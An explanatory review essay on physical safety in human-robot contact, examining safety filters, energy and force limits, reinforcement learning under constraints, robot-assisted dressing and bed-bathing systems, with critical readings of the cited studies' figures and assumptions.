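Multiplying the two probabilities still lets a gain in one offset a loss in the other. If the chance of success doubles, the preference score can fall by almost half and the plan will still rank higher. Only a score of exactly zero rules a plan out. A contact limit inside the product would therefore have the same weakness as a penalty, since a high enough chance of success could outweigh it.

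The language model is also too slow and unreliable to enforce a limit. It took about 29 seconds to answer a request, while the filter has to react within milliseconds. When a request differs too much from the examples in its prompt, the model tends to make up a function instead of indicating that it has none for the request. With the screwdriver example in its prompt, it could handle a request for an ice cream but not a request to fold paper into a square.

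Because the filter is outside the score, a bad function can make a handover awkward, but the arm still stays within the contact speed limit. The language model may choose that limit only from the menu, so the fastest setting is the outer limit. The researchers fixed both the setting and the sequence of skills in their experiments, so they did not test how well the language model chooses them.

Some requests could go on either side of this division. If a user doesn't want the screwdriver's tip to hit them, the system could choose the controller that is proven to stop before any contact. It could also allow contact and use a scoring function that favours motions with the tip turned away, but then the user's protection depends on the language model having written a good function. Thumm and colleagues describe both as acceptable solutions. I think a request to avoid injury belongs in the controller,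 because a mistake in a scoring function could go unnoticed until the tip touched someone.

### What users thought of it

In a study of 18 people, 16 of them with experience in robotics, a Franka arm picked up a screwdriver and handed it to each participant. Participants first tried the three controller settings and chose one. Nine chose the intermediate setting, nine chose the expert setting, and nobody chose the beginner setting, the only one that would keep the force on a clamped hand below 35 N in the calculation above.

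Participants then received the screwdriver from a baseline system that planned only for success, from *Text2Interaction* with a prepared request to point the handle towards them, and finally from *Text2Interaction* with a request of their own. They rated the robot on five-point scales after each stage.

Seventeen of the 18 participants preferred the prepared request to the baseline, and 15 agreed that the system took their preferences into account. Participants also felt more comfortable with the prepared request than with the baseline ($p\le0.025$). Twelve preferred how the robot responded to their own request over how it responded to the prepared one. Six had a strong preference about the controller setting.

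The study is good evidence that people care which way a screwdriver points and that a single sentence can be enough to tell the robot, but it is weaker evidence about comfort in physical contact. The comfort question was about working with the robot, and the researchers report no contact forces. The baseline always came first in the order they describe, so some of the improvement may come from practice. People with a robotics background may also accept faster contact than patients would.

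### Energy limits for each body part and tool

One contact speed for the whole body is too strict for some contacts and too lenient for others. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, replaced it with a limit on the arm's kinetic energy that depends on the body part, the shape of the tool and whether the arm could clamp the person. The filter works as before, except that possible contact is now acceptable if the arm's energy is below the relevant limit. Some of the limits are:

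| Body part | Blunt surface | Edge, body part clamped | Edge, body part free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 J | 0.02 J | 0.375 J |
| Lower arm | 1.3 J | 0.02 J | 0.375 J |
| Chest | 1.6 J | 0.02 J | 0.2 J |
| Face | 0.11 J | 0.02 J | 0.11 J |

Under the new limits, an arm with an effective mass of 4 kg could touch a free hand with an edge at up to 0.43 m/s, but a clamped hand at only 0.10 m/s. If a screwdriver's tip counts as an edge, both settings that participants chose in the earlier study would exceed the limit for a clamped hand.

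The filter checks the surfaces around the person and the other parts of the robot arm to determine whether clamping is possible. It rules out clamping against a surface if the body part can't reach that surface in time, if the gap is wider than the body part, or if every point of the arm is moving away from the surface. Otherwise it applies the stricter limit. It also adds up the thickness of body parts that might touch, since the arm could trap two hands in a gap too wide to trap one.

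The limits for blunt tools come from the ISO standard, while most of the limits for sharp tools come from studies of skin damage. As a result, a wedge-shaped tool may oddly carry 2.0 J when it hits a free hand, but a blunt one only 0.49 J. Contact below the wedge limit is unlikely to injure the skin but may still hurt. The limits for sharp tools assume that human skin behaves like the animal dew claws used in the experiments.

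A designer could put a person's own comfort threshold into the same table, and the filter would enforce it with the same proof. In ISO's model, though, a threshold of 35 N on a clamped hand corresponds to about 0.008 J, one sixtieth of the blunt limit, so the arm would have to slow to 0.06 m/s before touching the hand.

### What the energy limits gain

To measure how much each filter slows a robot down, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks at a table, such as stacking blocks and driving in screws. They then simulated a robot working beside them and calculated how much of its planned path it completed compared with a robot that had no filter. These are the results for a blunt tool:

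| Filter | Share of path completed |
|---|---|
| Stop whenever the person is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 7% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 39% |
| Stop just before possible contact | 59% |
| Energy limits, every contact treated as clamping | 82% |
| Energy limits, free and clamped contact distinguished | 93% |

On a physical arm, the full method reached 94%, compared with 56% for stopping before contact. In simulation, sharp tools gave almost the same results as blunt ones. This is puzzling because the published limits for blunt contact are the same whether or not the arm can clamp the person, so distinguishing those two cases should have made no difference for a blunt tool.

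The gain would probably be smaller in care settings. The people in these recordings were standing or sitting at a table, and most of their possible contacts with the robot were free. Someone lying in bed has a surface behind them, so the filter would treat most movements towards their body as possible clamping.

The researchers also made the arm collide with measuring equipment. In 100 clamping tests, covering five body parts and four tool shapes, the peak force never exceeded its limit. They entered the position of the simulated body part by hand, so these tests checked the energy calculation but not whether the system could track a person. A separate reaction, triggered by a force sensor, ended the clamping within 100 milliseconds.

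For free contact, the arm struck a pendulum 145 times, and the researchers used the height of each swing to calculate the energy the pendulum received. It was always below the limit. A struck object can receive less energy than the arm carries, so this doesn't confirm, as the researchers thought, that the arm's own energy was also below the limit. Even a perfectly elastic collision would transfer only about two thirds of the arm's energy to the lightest pendulum. The test does show how much energy reached the struck object, which is arguably what matters to the person.

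### What the proof assumes

The proof is only as good as its description of the person, the robot and the room.

The filter needs the position of every relevant body part, with a known maximum error and delay. The experiments used motion tracking. Thumm and colleagues also consider depth cameras and laser scanners suitable, but blankets, clothing or the robot's own arm could hide part of a patient from a camera.

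The 2022 filter assumes that a person moves at no more than 2 m/s, and the later one assumes no more than 1.6 m/s. Both papers take their figure from the same ISO standard. Assuming a lower speed lets the robot come closer, but someone who flinches or has a spasm might move faster than the filter assumes.

The energy version also assumes that people don't move into a painful contact, so it counts only the robot's speed. In ISO's model, a free hand that hits a stationary 4 kg arm at 1.6 m/s experiences about 320 N, above the 280 N limit for a short impact. A filter on the robot's energy can't prevent this because a stationary arm has no kinetic energy to limit.

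The filter needs an accurate model of the arm's mass and movement, and the arm must follow its planned path within a known error. The energy version of the filter also needs a map of every fixed object that could trap someone. It uses body measurements that cover 95% of people and relies on someone to tell it about a larger person. If a bed or wheelchair moved, the map would need updating.

If one of these assumptions fails, the filter may classify unsafe motions as safe. The policy's own caution could then matter a great deal, and how cautious it is depends on how it learned.

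### What a filter does to learning

Reinforcement learning normally links each command to its consequences, but a filter may make the robot do something other than what the policy commanded. The Munich researchers store the policy's original command with the outcome after the filter intervened, treating the filter as part of the environment.

A hard safety limit can give many different commands the same effect. If a person is standing close to the arm, commands to move towards them at 0.3, 0.5 or 1 m/s may all trigger the same stop. These commands then earn the same reward, so the policy can't learn from this that 0.3 m/s was the most sensible choice. None of the studies discussed here measures how much this slows learning.

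The policy may also come to rely on the filter. If the filter always stops the robot from rushing at a person and the policy receives no penalty, nothing in the reward discourages the rushing. Oh and colleagues therefore recommend using the same filter after training as during it. They also note that a policy that doesn't take its filter into account may keep proposing unsafe commands, which the filter keeps overriding, so the robot repeatedly starts and stops. A person being washed or dressed would probably find that unpleasant even if every contact were safe. A penalty for jerky movement or for each intervention could discourage it.

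On the other hand, a filter can make learning possible where the robot would otherwise keep colliding with people. Thumm and Althoff trained one policy with the filter and one without it, both in simulation with recorded human movements:

| Task | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a random goal near a person | About 20% of runs end in a dangerous collision, 65% succeed | No dangerous collisions, 65% succeed |
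| Reach a goal behind a person | Collisions in almost every run at first and in about 25% later, never learns to reach the goal | No dangerous collisions, learns to go around the person |

In the first task, the policy without the filter learned slightly faster. With the filter, about 25% of runs timed out, mostly because the person blocked the way, and in another 10% the person walked into the stopped arm. In the second task, the direct path led through the person. Collisions ended the run, so the policy without the filter rarely reached the space beyond the person. A large collision penalty didn't help.

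In later experiments in *Human-Robot Gym*, with the filter active throughout, policies learned to reach for targets and to pick up and place objects, but not to take an object from a person or stack blocks with a person. The researchers attribute the difficulty mainly to complex manipulation and human movement. They didn't train the same policies without the filter, so its contribution is unknown.

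### When a filter costs no performance

The theorem by Oh and colleagues, that a perfect filter costs no attainable performance, rests on a simple equality. Such a filter changes only unsafe commands, so the robot can carry out every safe command and no others. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the command that the robot executes when the policy proposes $a$ in state $s$, and $Q$ is the long-term reward that follows, then

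$$\max_{a}\,Q\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big)=\max_{a\,\in\,A_{\text{safe}}(s)}Q(s,a),$$

where $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of safe commands. The left side is the best that a policy can do behind the filter, and the right side is the best that it could do by choosing only safe commands itself. They are equal in every state, so the best filtered policy is as good as the best safe policy. Replacing many commands with the same one doesn't change the maximum, although it may make the maximum harder to find.

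The proof also requires bounded rewards and a learning method that converges, which requires enough exploration with the filter active. It doesn't establish how long learning takes. In tests with a simulated car, a filter that checked whether the car could still come to a stop allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. The final policies performed at least as well as those trained without a filter. Learning was clearly faster when the car had to circle close to a wall, where the filter prevented many crashes, but not when it had to drive to a goal.

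A second filter used a neural network to estimate which states were safe. It reduced violations but didn't eliminate them. Calculating the largest safe region exactly becomes impractical above about six dimensions, and a robot arm beside a moving person has far more.

The Munich filter is not perfect in the theorem's sense. It assumes that each body part could move in any direction at top speed, and it rejects any motion in which the arm cannot brake along its planned path, even if the arm could swerve safely. By the same argument, a policy behind the filter can do no better than the best policy limited to the motions it permits. The earlier comparison gives some idea of the possible loss. With sharp tools, treating every contact as clamping reduced the share of the path completed from 93% to 82%, although both versions protected the person.

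People also change how they behave around a robot, which breaks the theorem's assumption of fixed rules. Someone who has learned that the arm always stops may reach past it more often, causing more stops than in training. The filter would still protect them as long as its assumptions held, but the policy might no longer be the best one for that person.

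## Dressing robots: filtering out high forces or penalising them

The Munich filter can calculate a safe speed because its designers know the arm's mass and assume a top speed for the person. A dressing robot can't rely on that calculation because it touches the person through cloth for most of the task, and the force depends on how the sleeve stretches, slides and catches. The older of two dressing systems from the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University predicts the force of each possible movement and discards any movement whose predicted force is above a threshold. The newer one subtracts a penalty for force from a learned reward.

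Both approaches build on *One Policy to Dress Them All* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which trained a policy in simulation to pull a sleeve up an arm using only a depth camera. In 510 trials with 17 people, the policy covered 86% of the arm's length on average. Simulators reproduce the shape of cloth well enough for this, but not the force that cloth exerts on a body, so the robot has to learn about force from trials with real people.

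### Predicting the force of the next movement

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Force-Constrained Visual Policy*, kept the camera-based policy and added a neural network that predicts force. The network receives the camera's 3D view, the last five force readings from the robot's wrist and a candidate movement, and it predicts the force one step later. The researchers trained it on 264 dressing trials with 11 people. At each step, the robot then does the following:

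1. It samples a set of candidate movements, about 90% from the camera-based policy and 10% at random.
2. It predicts the force that each would cause.
3. It discards every candidate with a predicted force above 5.4 N.
4. It carries out the remaining candidate that the policy rates most probable.
5. If no candidate remains, it carries out the one with the lowest predicted force.

Because of the last rule, the threshold is not strict. In 4% of steps in the study below, every candidate exceeded it. The network can also be wrong about a candidate that passes. The system is built like a safety filter, but unlike the one in Munich, it isn't backed by a proof.

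The researchers chose 5.4 N after looking at the forces in successful, safe trials, and they expected it to be comfortable. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* puts pain onset at 100 N for both the forearm and the upper arm, so 5.4 N is closer to a comfort threshold than to a hard limit. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, though, because the wrist sensor measures the total pull on the gripper, and a tight cuff can concentrate that pull on a narrow strip of skin.

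Ten new participants then took part in 240 trials with a hospital gown and a cardigan, holding their arms still. A trial ended early if the measured force passed 15 N. The robot covered 81% of the arm with the filter and 71% without it. The average excess over 5.4 N was 0.09 N with the filter and 0.34 to 0.39 N in the two versions without it. Participants' median response to the version with the filter was "agree" on whether the force was appropriate and whether the process was comfortable, and they rated it significantly higher than either other version.

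Limiting the force improved the dressing. Real cloth stretches less and grips more than the simulated cloth, so the camera-based policy often got the sleeve caught. A caught sleeve raises the force, so discarding high-force movements steered the robot away from snags.

A small average excess can still include a few hard pulls, as with the average costs in constrained training. One step in a hundred at 14.3 N would produce the same 0.089 N if the rest stayed within the threshold. The published figures allow a rough estimate of where the excess came from. A movement that passes the filter can exceed the threshold only by as much as the prediction was wrong, and the prediction error averaged 0.048 N on the new participants. If that average also holds for the filtered trials, at least 0.041 N of the 0.089 N came from the 4% of steps in which no candidate passed. The force in those steps would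 then have averaged 1 to 2.2 N above the threshold. Sun and colleagues suggest sampling candidates until one passes, which would address this part of the excess, and setting the threshold a little lower to allow for prediction errors.

### Filter, penalty and constraint on still arms

The same paper contains the most direct comparison of a filter with the alternatives. The researchers used two simulators with different settings and treated the second as a stand-in for the real world. The force threshold was 40 in the simulator's own units, and all the arms were still.

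| Method | Share of arm dressed | Average force above threshold | Training runs in the second simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-based policy alone | 0.77 | 45.5 | 0 |
| Force filter | 0.74 | 2.7 | 225 |
| Penalty, whole policy retrained | 0.58 | 7.5 | 7,987 |
| Penalty, only a correction to the policy learned | 0.77 | 24.6 | 8,190 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 0.52 | 4.8 | 8,278 |
| Lowest predicted force at every step, no camera-based policy | 0.51 | 36.1 | 225 |

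The filter had the lowest excess force, lost little dressing performance and needed about a thirty-fifth of the data. Learning to predict force is easier than learning a whole policy by trial and error. A different penalty weight might have improved the penalised versions, so the table doesn't rule out penalties in general.

The last row suggests that the filter's fallback rule is risky. A robot that always chose the lowest predicted force still ended up with high forces, probably because a movement that is gentle now can lead to a snag a few steps later. The filter uses this rule only when it has no permitted candidate, but the force is already high at those moments.

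### Preferences about progress, not comfort

People with tremor or spasticity can't always hold an arm still, and anyone's arm gets tired. In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a robot to dress people who move. They first trained a camera-based policy in simulation, again with still arms, and recorded 192 trials in which it dressed eight moving people. They then fine-tuned the policy on these recordings, adjusting the already trained network with a smaller set of new data. The fine-tuned policy also receives the wrist force, which rescales and shifts the network's visual features so that the robot can react to a tug the camera can't see.

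Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning requires a reward for every recorded step. In simulation, a program can measure how far the sleeve has moved up the arm, but the researchers could not measure this on a real arm. They trained a reward model on 8,000 comparisons between camera images, using the Bradley-Terry formula. For half of the pairs, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, chose the image that better matched the goal of "successfully dressing the jacket onto the arm". For the other half, both images came from the same trial, and the researchers automatically labelled the later one as better.

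Neither kind of label measures comfort. The vision-language model rates only how well the jacket is going on, and the other kind of label ranks the later image higher even if the sleeve has snagged and the pull is growing. The learned reward therefore measures dressing progress, and only the separate force penalty discourages hard contact.

The two kinds of label partly correct each other's errors. Labels based on time order are misleading when a trial goes wrong, and the vision-language model's labels are inconsistent when a pair is ambiguous. In a small test with three people and nine trials per version, the policy trained on both covered 73% of the upper arm, compared with 66% for the model's labels alone and 61% for time order alone.

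Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback*, describe labelling errors they saw in an earlier dressing project at the same laboratory. The model sometimes failed to detect that the robot was holding the garment and described the person as already dressed. It also reported a clothes hanger that wasn't there. In simulated tasks, training often still worked with 25% of the labels wrong, but with medium-quality data, success at opening a drawer fell from 95% to 52%.

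Error rates vary widely between models and tasks. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, tested two small models on seven simulated tasks and found 48% to 75% of their labels correct. Always choosing the first image would have scored 49.5%. On four of the tasks, one model chose the second image in at least 80% of the queries, even though the researchers showed every pair in both orders. In *VLM-AR3L* (2026), the larger Gemini 2.0 Flash was correct more than 70% of the time on every task. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, found that models often declined to answer when pairs were visually difficult, and reduced this by selecting pairs that were easier to tell apart. None of these three papers concerns dressing, and Hao and colleagues don't report how accurate their own labels were.

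Müller and Kudenko also describe a way to limit the damage from wrong labels. Instead of adding the learned score $\Phi$ itself to the reward, they add only its change from one state $s$ to the next state $s'$:

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

These terms cancel out over a whole run and leave the best policy unchanged, so wrong labels can slow learning but can't make a bad policy optimal. Adding the learned score directly interfered with learning in three of five tasks. The dressing policy uses its learned score directly, so it lacks this protection. Adding the protection would require a separate, reliable signal that the arm is dressed, and the researchers learned a reward because they had no such signal.

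### A penalty that stops rising at 8 N

The full reward for a step with contact force $F$ is

$$r = r_{\text{pref}} - 0.1\,\min\!\Big(1,\;\frac{F}{8}\Big)^{2},$$

clipped to stay between −1 and 1. Hao and colleagues chose 8 N because 95% of the forces in their recordings were below it. Up to that point the penalty rises ever more steeply, and beyond it the penalty is flat.

| Force | Penalty for one step |
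|---|---|
| 4 N | 0.025 |
| 5.4 N (the older system's threshold) | 0.046 |
| 8 N | 0.100 |
| 18 N | 0.100 |
| 50 N | 0.100 |

The penalty stops increasing once the force reaches 8 N. Suppose the robot can free a caught sleeve with either one tug at 18 N or two steps at 7 N. The tug incurs a penalty of 0.100 and the two steps a total of 0.153, so the robot is penalised less for the harder pull, even before counting the time saved.

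The penalty is also small, at most 0.1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an image with a learned reward 0.1 higher than another's should win 52.5% of comparisons, so a state that looks barely further along can outweigh the largest force penalty. Clipping can also remove the penalty, because a learned reward of 1.1 or more gives a total of 1 at any force. The paper doesn't give the range of the learned rewards, so it is unclear how often this happened.

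A cap prevents one false spike from dominating training, which is useful because the robot estimates force from its joint torques, and these estimates are noisy. The cap also affected only the 5% of recorded steps above 8 N, but those steps matter most for safety, and the reward treats them all alike.

The trained policy has no rule that compares the force with a limit. The study's 18 N limit was part of the trial protocol. The researchers ended a trial if the force passed this limit, if the robot made no progress for more than ten steps, or if the participant asked them to stop. They cite the older study for the 18 N value, although that study stopped at 15 N. Venkataraman and colleagues used 7 N for tests on a manikin and a robot arm. Anyone who deployed the policy elsewhere would have to add a force limit and decide what the robot should do on reaching it. If the robot froze, it could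 leave the person with one arm in a tight sleeve that the gripper still holds.

### Results with moving arms

Hao and colleagues compared the two systems in simulation on 14 arm movements, three garments and four body sizes, with 1,680 trials per method. They measured how much of the upper arm the sleeve covered. The upper arm is the harder part to dress because the sleeve has to pass the elbow first.

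| Method | Share of upper arm dressed |
|---|---|
| Camera-based policy, not fine-tuned | 0.36 |
| The same policy with the force filter | 0.37 |
| Fine-tuned without force readings | 0.44 |
| Fine-tuned with force readings (the new policy) | 0.64 |

They then ran 264 trials with 12 people aged 21 to 39, using two garments with long, narrow sleeves that were not in the training data. Participants waved, used a phone or made one of five other movements during dressing. Each person had 14 trials with the new policy but only four with each of the two older methods, because more trials would have tired their arms. The three methods can therefore be compared on 48 trials each, with the same people, garments and movements.

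In these matched trials, the new policy covered more of the arm than either older method. When asked whether the force was appropriate and whether the dressing was comfortable, participants gave a median answer of "agree" for the new policy and "neutral" or "somewhat agree" for the older methods. The differences on both questions were statistically significant. Over all 168 of its trials, the new policy covered 85% of the whole arm and 74% of the upper arm.

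The paper reports no measured forces for any of the methods, so the ratings are the only evidence about contact. They are hard to interpret because the methods also differed in how often they succeeded. Someone with a sleeve stuck at the elbow may give low marks for force and comfort even if the robot pulled gently. The ratings show that people had a better experience with the new policy, but not that it used less force.

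It did worst when people lowered their arms, covering only 40% of the upper arm, compared with at least 73% for every other movement. The sleeve hid most of the lowered arm from the camera, and some participants pulled the garment and the gripper down hard. In one failure, the sleeve caught beneath the elbow. The researchers suspect that the recordings contained few such forces because the training garments had wide or elastic sleeves. The flat penalty may have added to the problem, because if a person pulls with 12 N, the reward is the same whether the robot gives way until the force is 9 N or resists until it is 17 N.

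### Does prediction fail when the person moves?

Hao and colleagues argue that the filter did poorly because it has to predict force without knowing where the arm will go next. This is plausible because each step of the new system takes about a second on the real robot, and in that time an arm can move far from where the camera last saw it. The original force network also learned from people holding still, and none of its inputs directly describes how the arm is moving.

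Their simulated filter also differs from the original. It predicts the total force over the next five steps and discards a movement if the total exceeds 40 N, an average of 8 N per step. A movement with one step at 30 N and four at 2 N would therefore pass, because the total is 38 N. A looser filter changes the robot's behaviour less often, which could help explain why adding it raised the result only from 0.36 to 0.37.

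The researchers don't report how large the prediction errors were with moving arms or how often the filter discarded anything, so they haven't tested their explanation directly. The camera-based policy could explain the results just as well. It proposes most of the movements the filter chooses from, and it had never trained with a moving arm. If it rarely proposes a movement that gets the sleeve past a moving elbow, even perfect force predictions won't help much. The new policy, by contrast, had learned from 204 recorded runs in the test simulator before the simulated comparison, and from the 192 real trials before the human study.

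The version without force readings helps to separate these effects. Fine-tuning raised the result from 0.36 to 0.44 without force readings and to 0.64 with them, so the extra data alone explain less than a third of the improvement. This is good evidence for using force as an input to the policy, but not for the force penalty, because the researchers did not test a version without the penalty.

The comparison also evaluates the filter mainly by how much of the arm it dresses, although the filter's purpose is to limit force. A fairer test would apply the filter to the fine-tuned policy's movements and measure the forces with and without it. The two methods are compatible, since a filter can discard high-force movements proposed by a policy that senses force, but neither paper tests them together.

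### Dressing research in 2026

Later work has focused on tracking the person and the garment more closely. In *Dual-Arm Robot-Assisted Dressing with Differentiable Clothing Simulation*, Liu, Han and Wang (2026) simulate a coat in real time while a two-armed robot puts both sleeves on a person. They argue that policies trained in advance lose track of the garment's exact state. A live simulation could in principle also predict force, but it would need the coat's stiffness and friction. The Carnegie Mellon researchers had also found simulated cloth forces too inaccurate to rely on.

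In *Dressing in Motion* (2026), Sun, Wang and colleagues, a different team based mainly in Hong Kong, address arm movement with a policy that neither senses nor predicts force. Their robot learned from 210 demonstrations in which a person controlled it remotely to dress arms that were held still. During dressing, it tracks the bare skin just ahead of the sleeve and adjusts its path as the arm moves. Because it updates its commands many times a second, it has much less need to predict where the arm will be.

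Nine people tested it with three garments and six arm movements, in 36 trials per method. It covered 88% of the arm on average and received the best comfort ratings of the methods compared, but did worse when people swung their arms widely and fast. The researchers criticise the 2025 Carnegie Mellon policy for adapting too slowly but did not include it in their tests. They set the safety threshold for force at the robot's tool to 120 N, almost seven times the force at which the Carnegie Mellon trials stopped and above the 100 N pain-onset value for the arm.

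## Bed bathing: ranking comfort limits across the body

A dressing robot touches people mostly through the garment it holds, but a robot that washes someone in bed may have to reach across them. Its forearm may be on their stomach and its elbow against their shoulder while it wipes their far arm with a sponge. Lifting the forearm can then press the elbow harder into the shoulder. *PrioriTouch*, which researchers at Cornell University and the Toyota Research Institute presented in 2025, learns which body parts' comfort thresholds should take priority when the robot can't satisfy them all.

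Keeping the arm clear of the body would avoid the conflict but put much of the body out of reach. In *Whole-arm Tactile Sensing for Beneficial and Acceptable Contact During Robotic Assistance*, Grice, Killpack and colleagues simulated a robot beside a person in a wheelchair and found that a safety margin of 11.8 cm ruled out half of the gripper poses near the person that the robot could otherwise reach. They therefore let the arm touch people and covered it with pressure-sensing fabric. *RABBIT* (Madan, Valdez and colleagues, 2024) describes the Cornell group's earlier bathing robot, which uses colour and thermal cameras to distinguish dry, soapy and wet skin, and compliant hardware and software to keep contact gentle.

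### From a pain limit to a comfort threshold

The *PrioriTouch* researchers calculate a starting threshold for each body part $b$ as

$$f^{\max}(b)=0.7\times f^{\text{pain}}(b)\times S(b),$$

where $f^{\text{pain}}$ is a published pain limit and $S$ is a sensitivity ratio between 0 and 1. With a pain limit of 100 N and a ratio of 0.4, the threshold is 28 N.

The ratio comes from a survey of 98 adults aged 32 to 77, half of whom reported a disability. They looked at a sketch of a soft, inflated home-helper robot and used a body outline with 37 regions to mark where they would accept its touch. A region's ratio is the number of times participants chose it, divided by the number for the most popular region. If participants chose the most popular region 80 times and the stomach 32 times, the stomach's ratio would be 0.4. Participants chose the arms and hands most often, favoured the back for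 firmer support, and rarely chose the buttocks or genitals.

These answers show where people would accept touch, but not how much force they would accept. Someone who doesn't want a robot's arm on their stomach at all gets the same 28 N threshold as someone who wouldn't mind 40 N. No robot touched the survey participants, and the researchers note that stated preferences can differ from comfort in real contact. They treat the thresholds as a starting point for each user to correct.

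The pain limits are the 75th-percentile values from Behrens and colleagues, which for the abdomen are 60 N for pinching and 90 N for impact. *PrioriTouch* doesn't specify which of the two it uses, but pinching is closer to an arm resting on someone. The factor of 0.7 alone would lower 60 N to 42 N. Participants in the pain study first felt pain in the abdomen at an average of 43 N, so most of the protection has to come from the survey ratio.

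With a ratio of 0.4, the stomach's threshold is 17 N. The curve that Behrens and colleagues fitted implies that even this force hurts about a quarter of women and 6% of men. These shares are rough because the group had only 13 women, and a padded robot arm would probably hurt fewer people than the small test pad. Still, a comfort threshold calculated this way can exceed a particular person's pain threshold.

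### When the robot can't satisfy every threshold

Suppose the arm has to apply a total of 50 N to the stomach and shoulder to keep the sponge in place, and can only shift load between them. The thresholds are 17 N for the stomach and 28 N for the shoulder, which add up to only 45 N.

| Priority | Force on stomach | Force on shoulder |
|---|---|---|
| Before any adjustment | 30 N | 20 N |
| Stomach first | 17 N | 33 N |
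| Shoulder first | 22 N | 28 N |

The ranking determines which body part takes the extra 5 N. Only changing the task, such as by leaving that patch of skin unwashed, would eliminate the extra force.

The robot carries out the ranking with a controller that Sentis and Khatib (2004) introduced for humanoid robots in *Task-Oriented Control of Humanoid Robots Through Prioritization*. Each objective has its own set of joint torques, and the controller combines them as

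$$\tau=\tau_1+N_1^{\mathsf T}\big(\tau_2+N_2^{\mathsf T}(\tau_3+\dots)\big),$$

where $\tau_k$ contains the torques that serve objective $k$, and $N_k^{\mathsf T}$ removes any part of the lower-ranked torques that would disturb it. Engineers call the motions that remain the null space of the higher objective. Holding out an arm and swivelling the elbow while the hand stays still is a motion in the null space of the hand's position.

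Every objective uses up some of the arm's freedom to move. A seven-joint arm can move in seven independent ways. Keeping a sponge at an exact position and angle takes six of them, and regulating the force at one contact takes one. If the controller ranks the sponge first and the force on the stomach second, it has no freedom left to regulate the force on the shoulder. If it ranks four contacts first, it can still control the sponge's position but not its angle.

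Sentis and Khatib simulated a 24-joint humanoid reaching for a target that its joint limits kept it from reaching. When balance and reaching had equal priority, the robot's balance was off by up to 3 cm and its hand stopped 22 cm from the target. When balance had higher priority, the balance error fell to 2 mm and the hand stopped 24 cm from the target.

In *PrioriTouch*, an objective for a body part is zero while the force is below the threshold and then grows with the excess. The control formula in the paper has no such cut-off:

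$$\text{acceleration}=-K_f\,\big(f-f^{\max}\big).$$

When the force is above the threshold, this objective moves the arm away from the body. Taken literally, it would also push the arm into the body whenever the force was lower, until the force reached the threshold. The working controller presumably switches the objective off below the threshold, as the table above assumes. It still starts correcting only once the force is too high, so the force can briefly exceed even the top-ranked threshold.

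The force on a body part is also defined as the largest single contact force on it, not the total. If two parts of the robot each press on the stomach with 16 N, the force counts as 16 N, which is below the 17 N threshold, although the stomach carries 32 N.

### Learning the order from complaints

Users describe what they feel to the robot in ordinary words. Software matches each remark to a body part and one of four requests: a large decrease, a small decrease, a small increase or a large increase. For example, "My stomach hurts a bit" becomes a small decrease for the abdomen. The robot changes that body part's threshold and then looks for a better order.

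Seven body parts can be ranked in 5,040 ways, too many to try one by one. The researchers therefore use a contextual bandit, a learning method that observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a reward for it, without planning further ahead. Theirs fills the ranking from the top, one position at a time. It chooses the candidate with the highest value of

$$\hat\theta^{\mathsf T}z+\alpha\sqrt{z^{\mathsf T}A^{-1}z}.$$

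Here $z$ describes the situation: the force on each body part, the distance from the planned path and the positions already filled. The first term is the expected reward. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which is scaled by $\alpha$ and shrinks as the bandit collects data from similar situations. If the stomach has an expected reward of 0.6 and a bonus of 0.1, and the shoulder has 0.5 and 0.4, the bandit puts the shoulder first, because its larger uncertainty bonus brings its total to 0.9, compared with 0.7 for the stomach.

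The published pseudocode can't be exactly what the researchers ran. It keeps one set of weights $\hat\theta$ per position and uses the same $z$ for every candidate, so all candidates for a position would tie. The working version probably has separate weights for each body part. The paper also leaves it unclear where the wiping motion belongs in the ranking. The formal problem ranks it alongside the force objectives, so it can come above someone's comfort threshold, but the practical version ranks only body parts.

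The reward for each position in the ranking has two parts. The first is positive if the position holds the body part that the user mentioned, and otherwise subtracts points based on how far off the ranking is. The second subtracts points for the largest excess over any threshold. The controller follows the finished order strictly, but the bandit chooses that order using a weighted sum of the two parts, so a better match with the user's complaint can outweigh some excess force elsewhere.

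### Trying new orders on a simulated body

A bandit learns by trying options it is unsure about, and on a real person that could mean a sudden increase in force on the wrong body part. After each piece of feedback, the robot therefore does the following:

1. It updates the threshold and records its own position, the person's posture and the contacts.
2. It moves its arm away to a preset safe position.
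3. It sets up a simulated copy of itself and the person in the recorded state.
4. It tries different orders in the simulation until the bandit settles on one.
5. It returns to the person and continues with the new order.

In the human study, an overhead camera supplied the posture for the simulated body. Learning took 52 seconds on average, and the pauses for it fell to about 30 seconds as the robot's estimates improved. That is a long wait for someone who is wet and undressed, but the alternative the researchers tried, reinforcement learning that adds corrections to an existing controller, had not reduced threshold violations at all after 20 minutes of training.

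The simulation can show that relieving the stomach would overload the shoulder, but not that 28 N on the shoulder is already too much for this person, because it evaluates every order using the robot's current threshold estimates. It also needs a realistic body model. When the researchers reduced the fit of the simulated body's shape to a quality setting of 75%, the robot needed 12% more feedback. They did not report how errors in the body's stiffness affect the forces.

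### What the tests measured

In simulated bed bathing, a robot arm on a wheelchair touched seven regions of a patient's body while wiping the limbs. In tests with four wiping paths and three simulated patients with different preferences, the learned ranking led to significantly fewer threshold violations than either a fixed ranking based on the survey or a simple rule that prioritizes the body part furthest over its threshold. The fixed ranking could finish faster but was less comfortable. An older controller for reaching through clutter, adapted to the same paths, had about three times as many violations as *PrioriTouch*.

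A violation here is a time step in which a force exceeds its threshold. A step at 1 N over counts the same as a step at 50 N over, so fewer violations may not mean lower peaks. The researchers also report the average force on each body part, but averages hide peaks too. The simulated patients complained according to thresholds from the same formula that the robot starts with, so this test could not show whether the formula suits real people.

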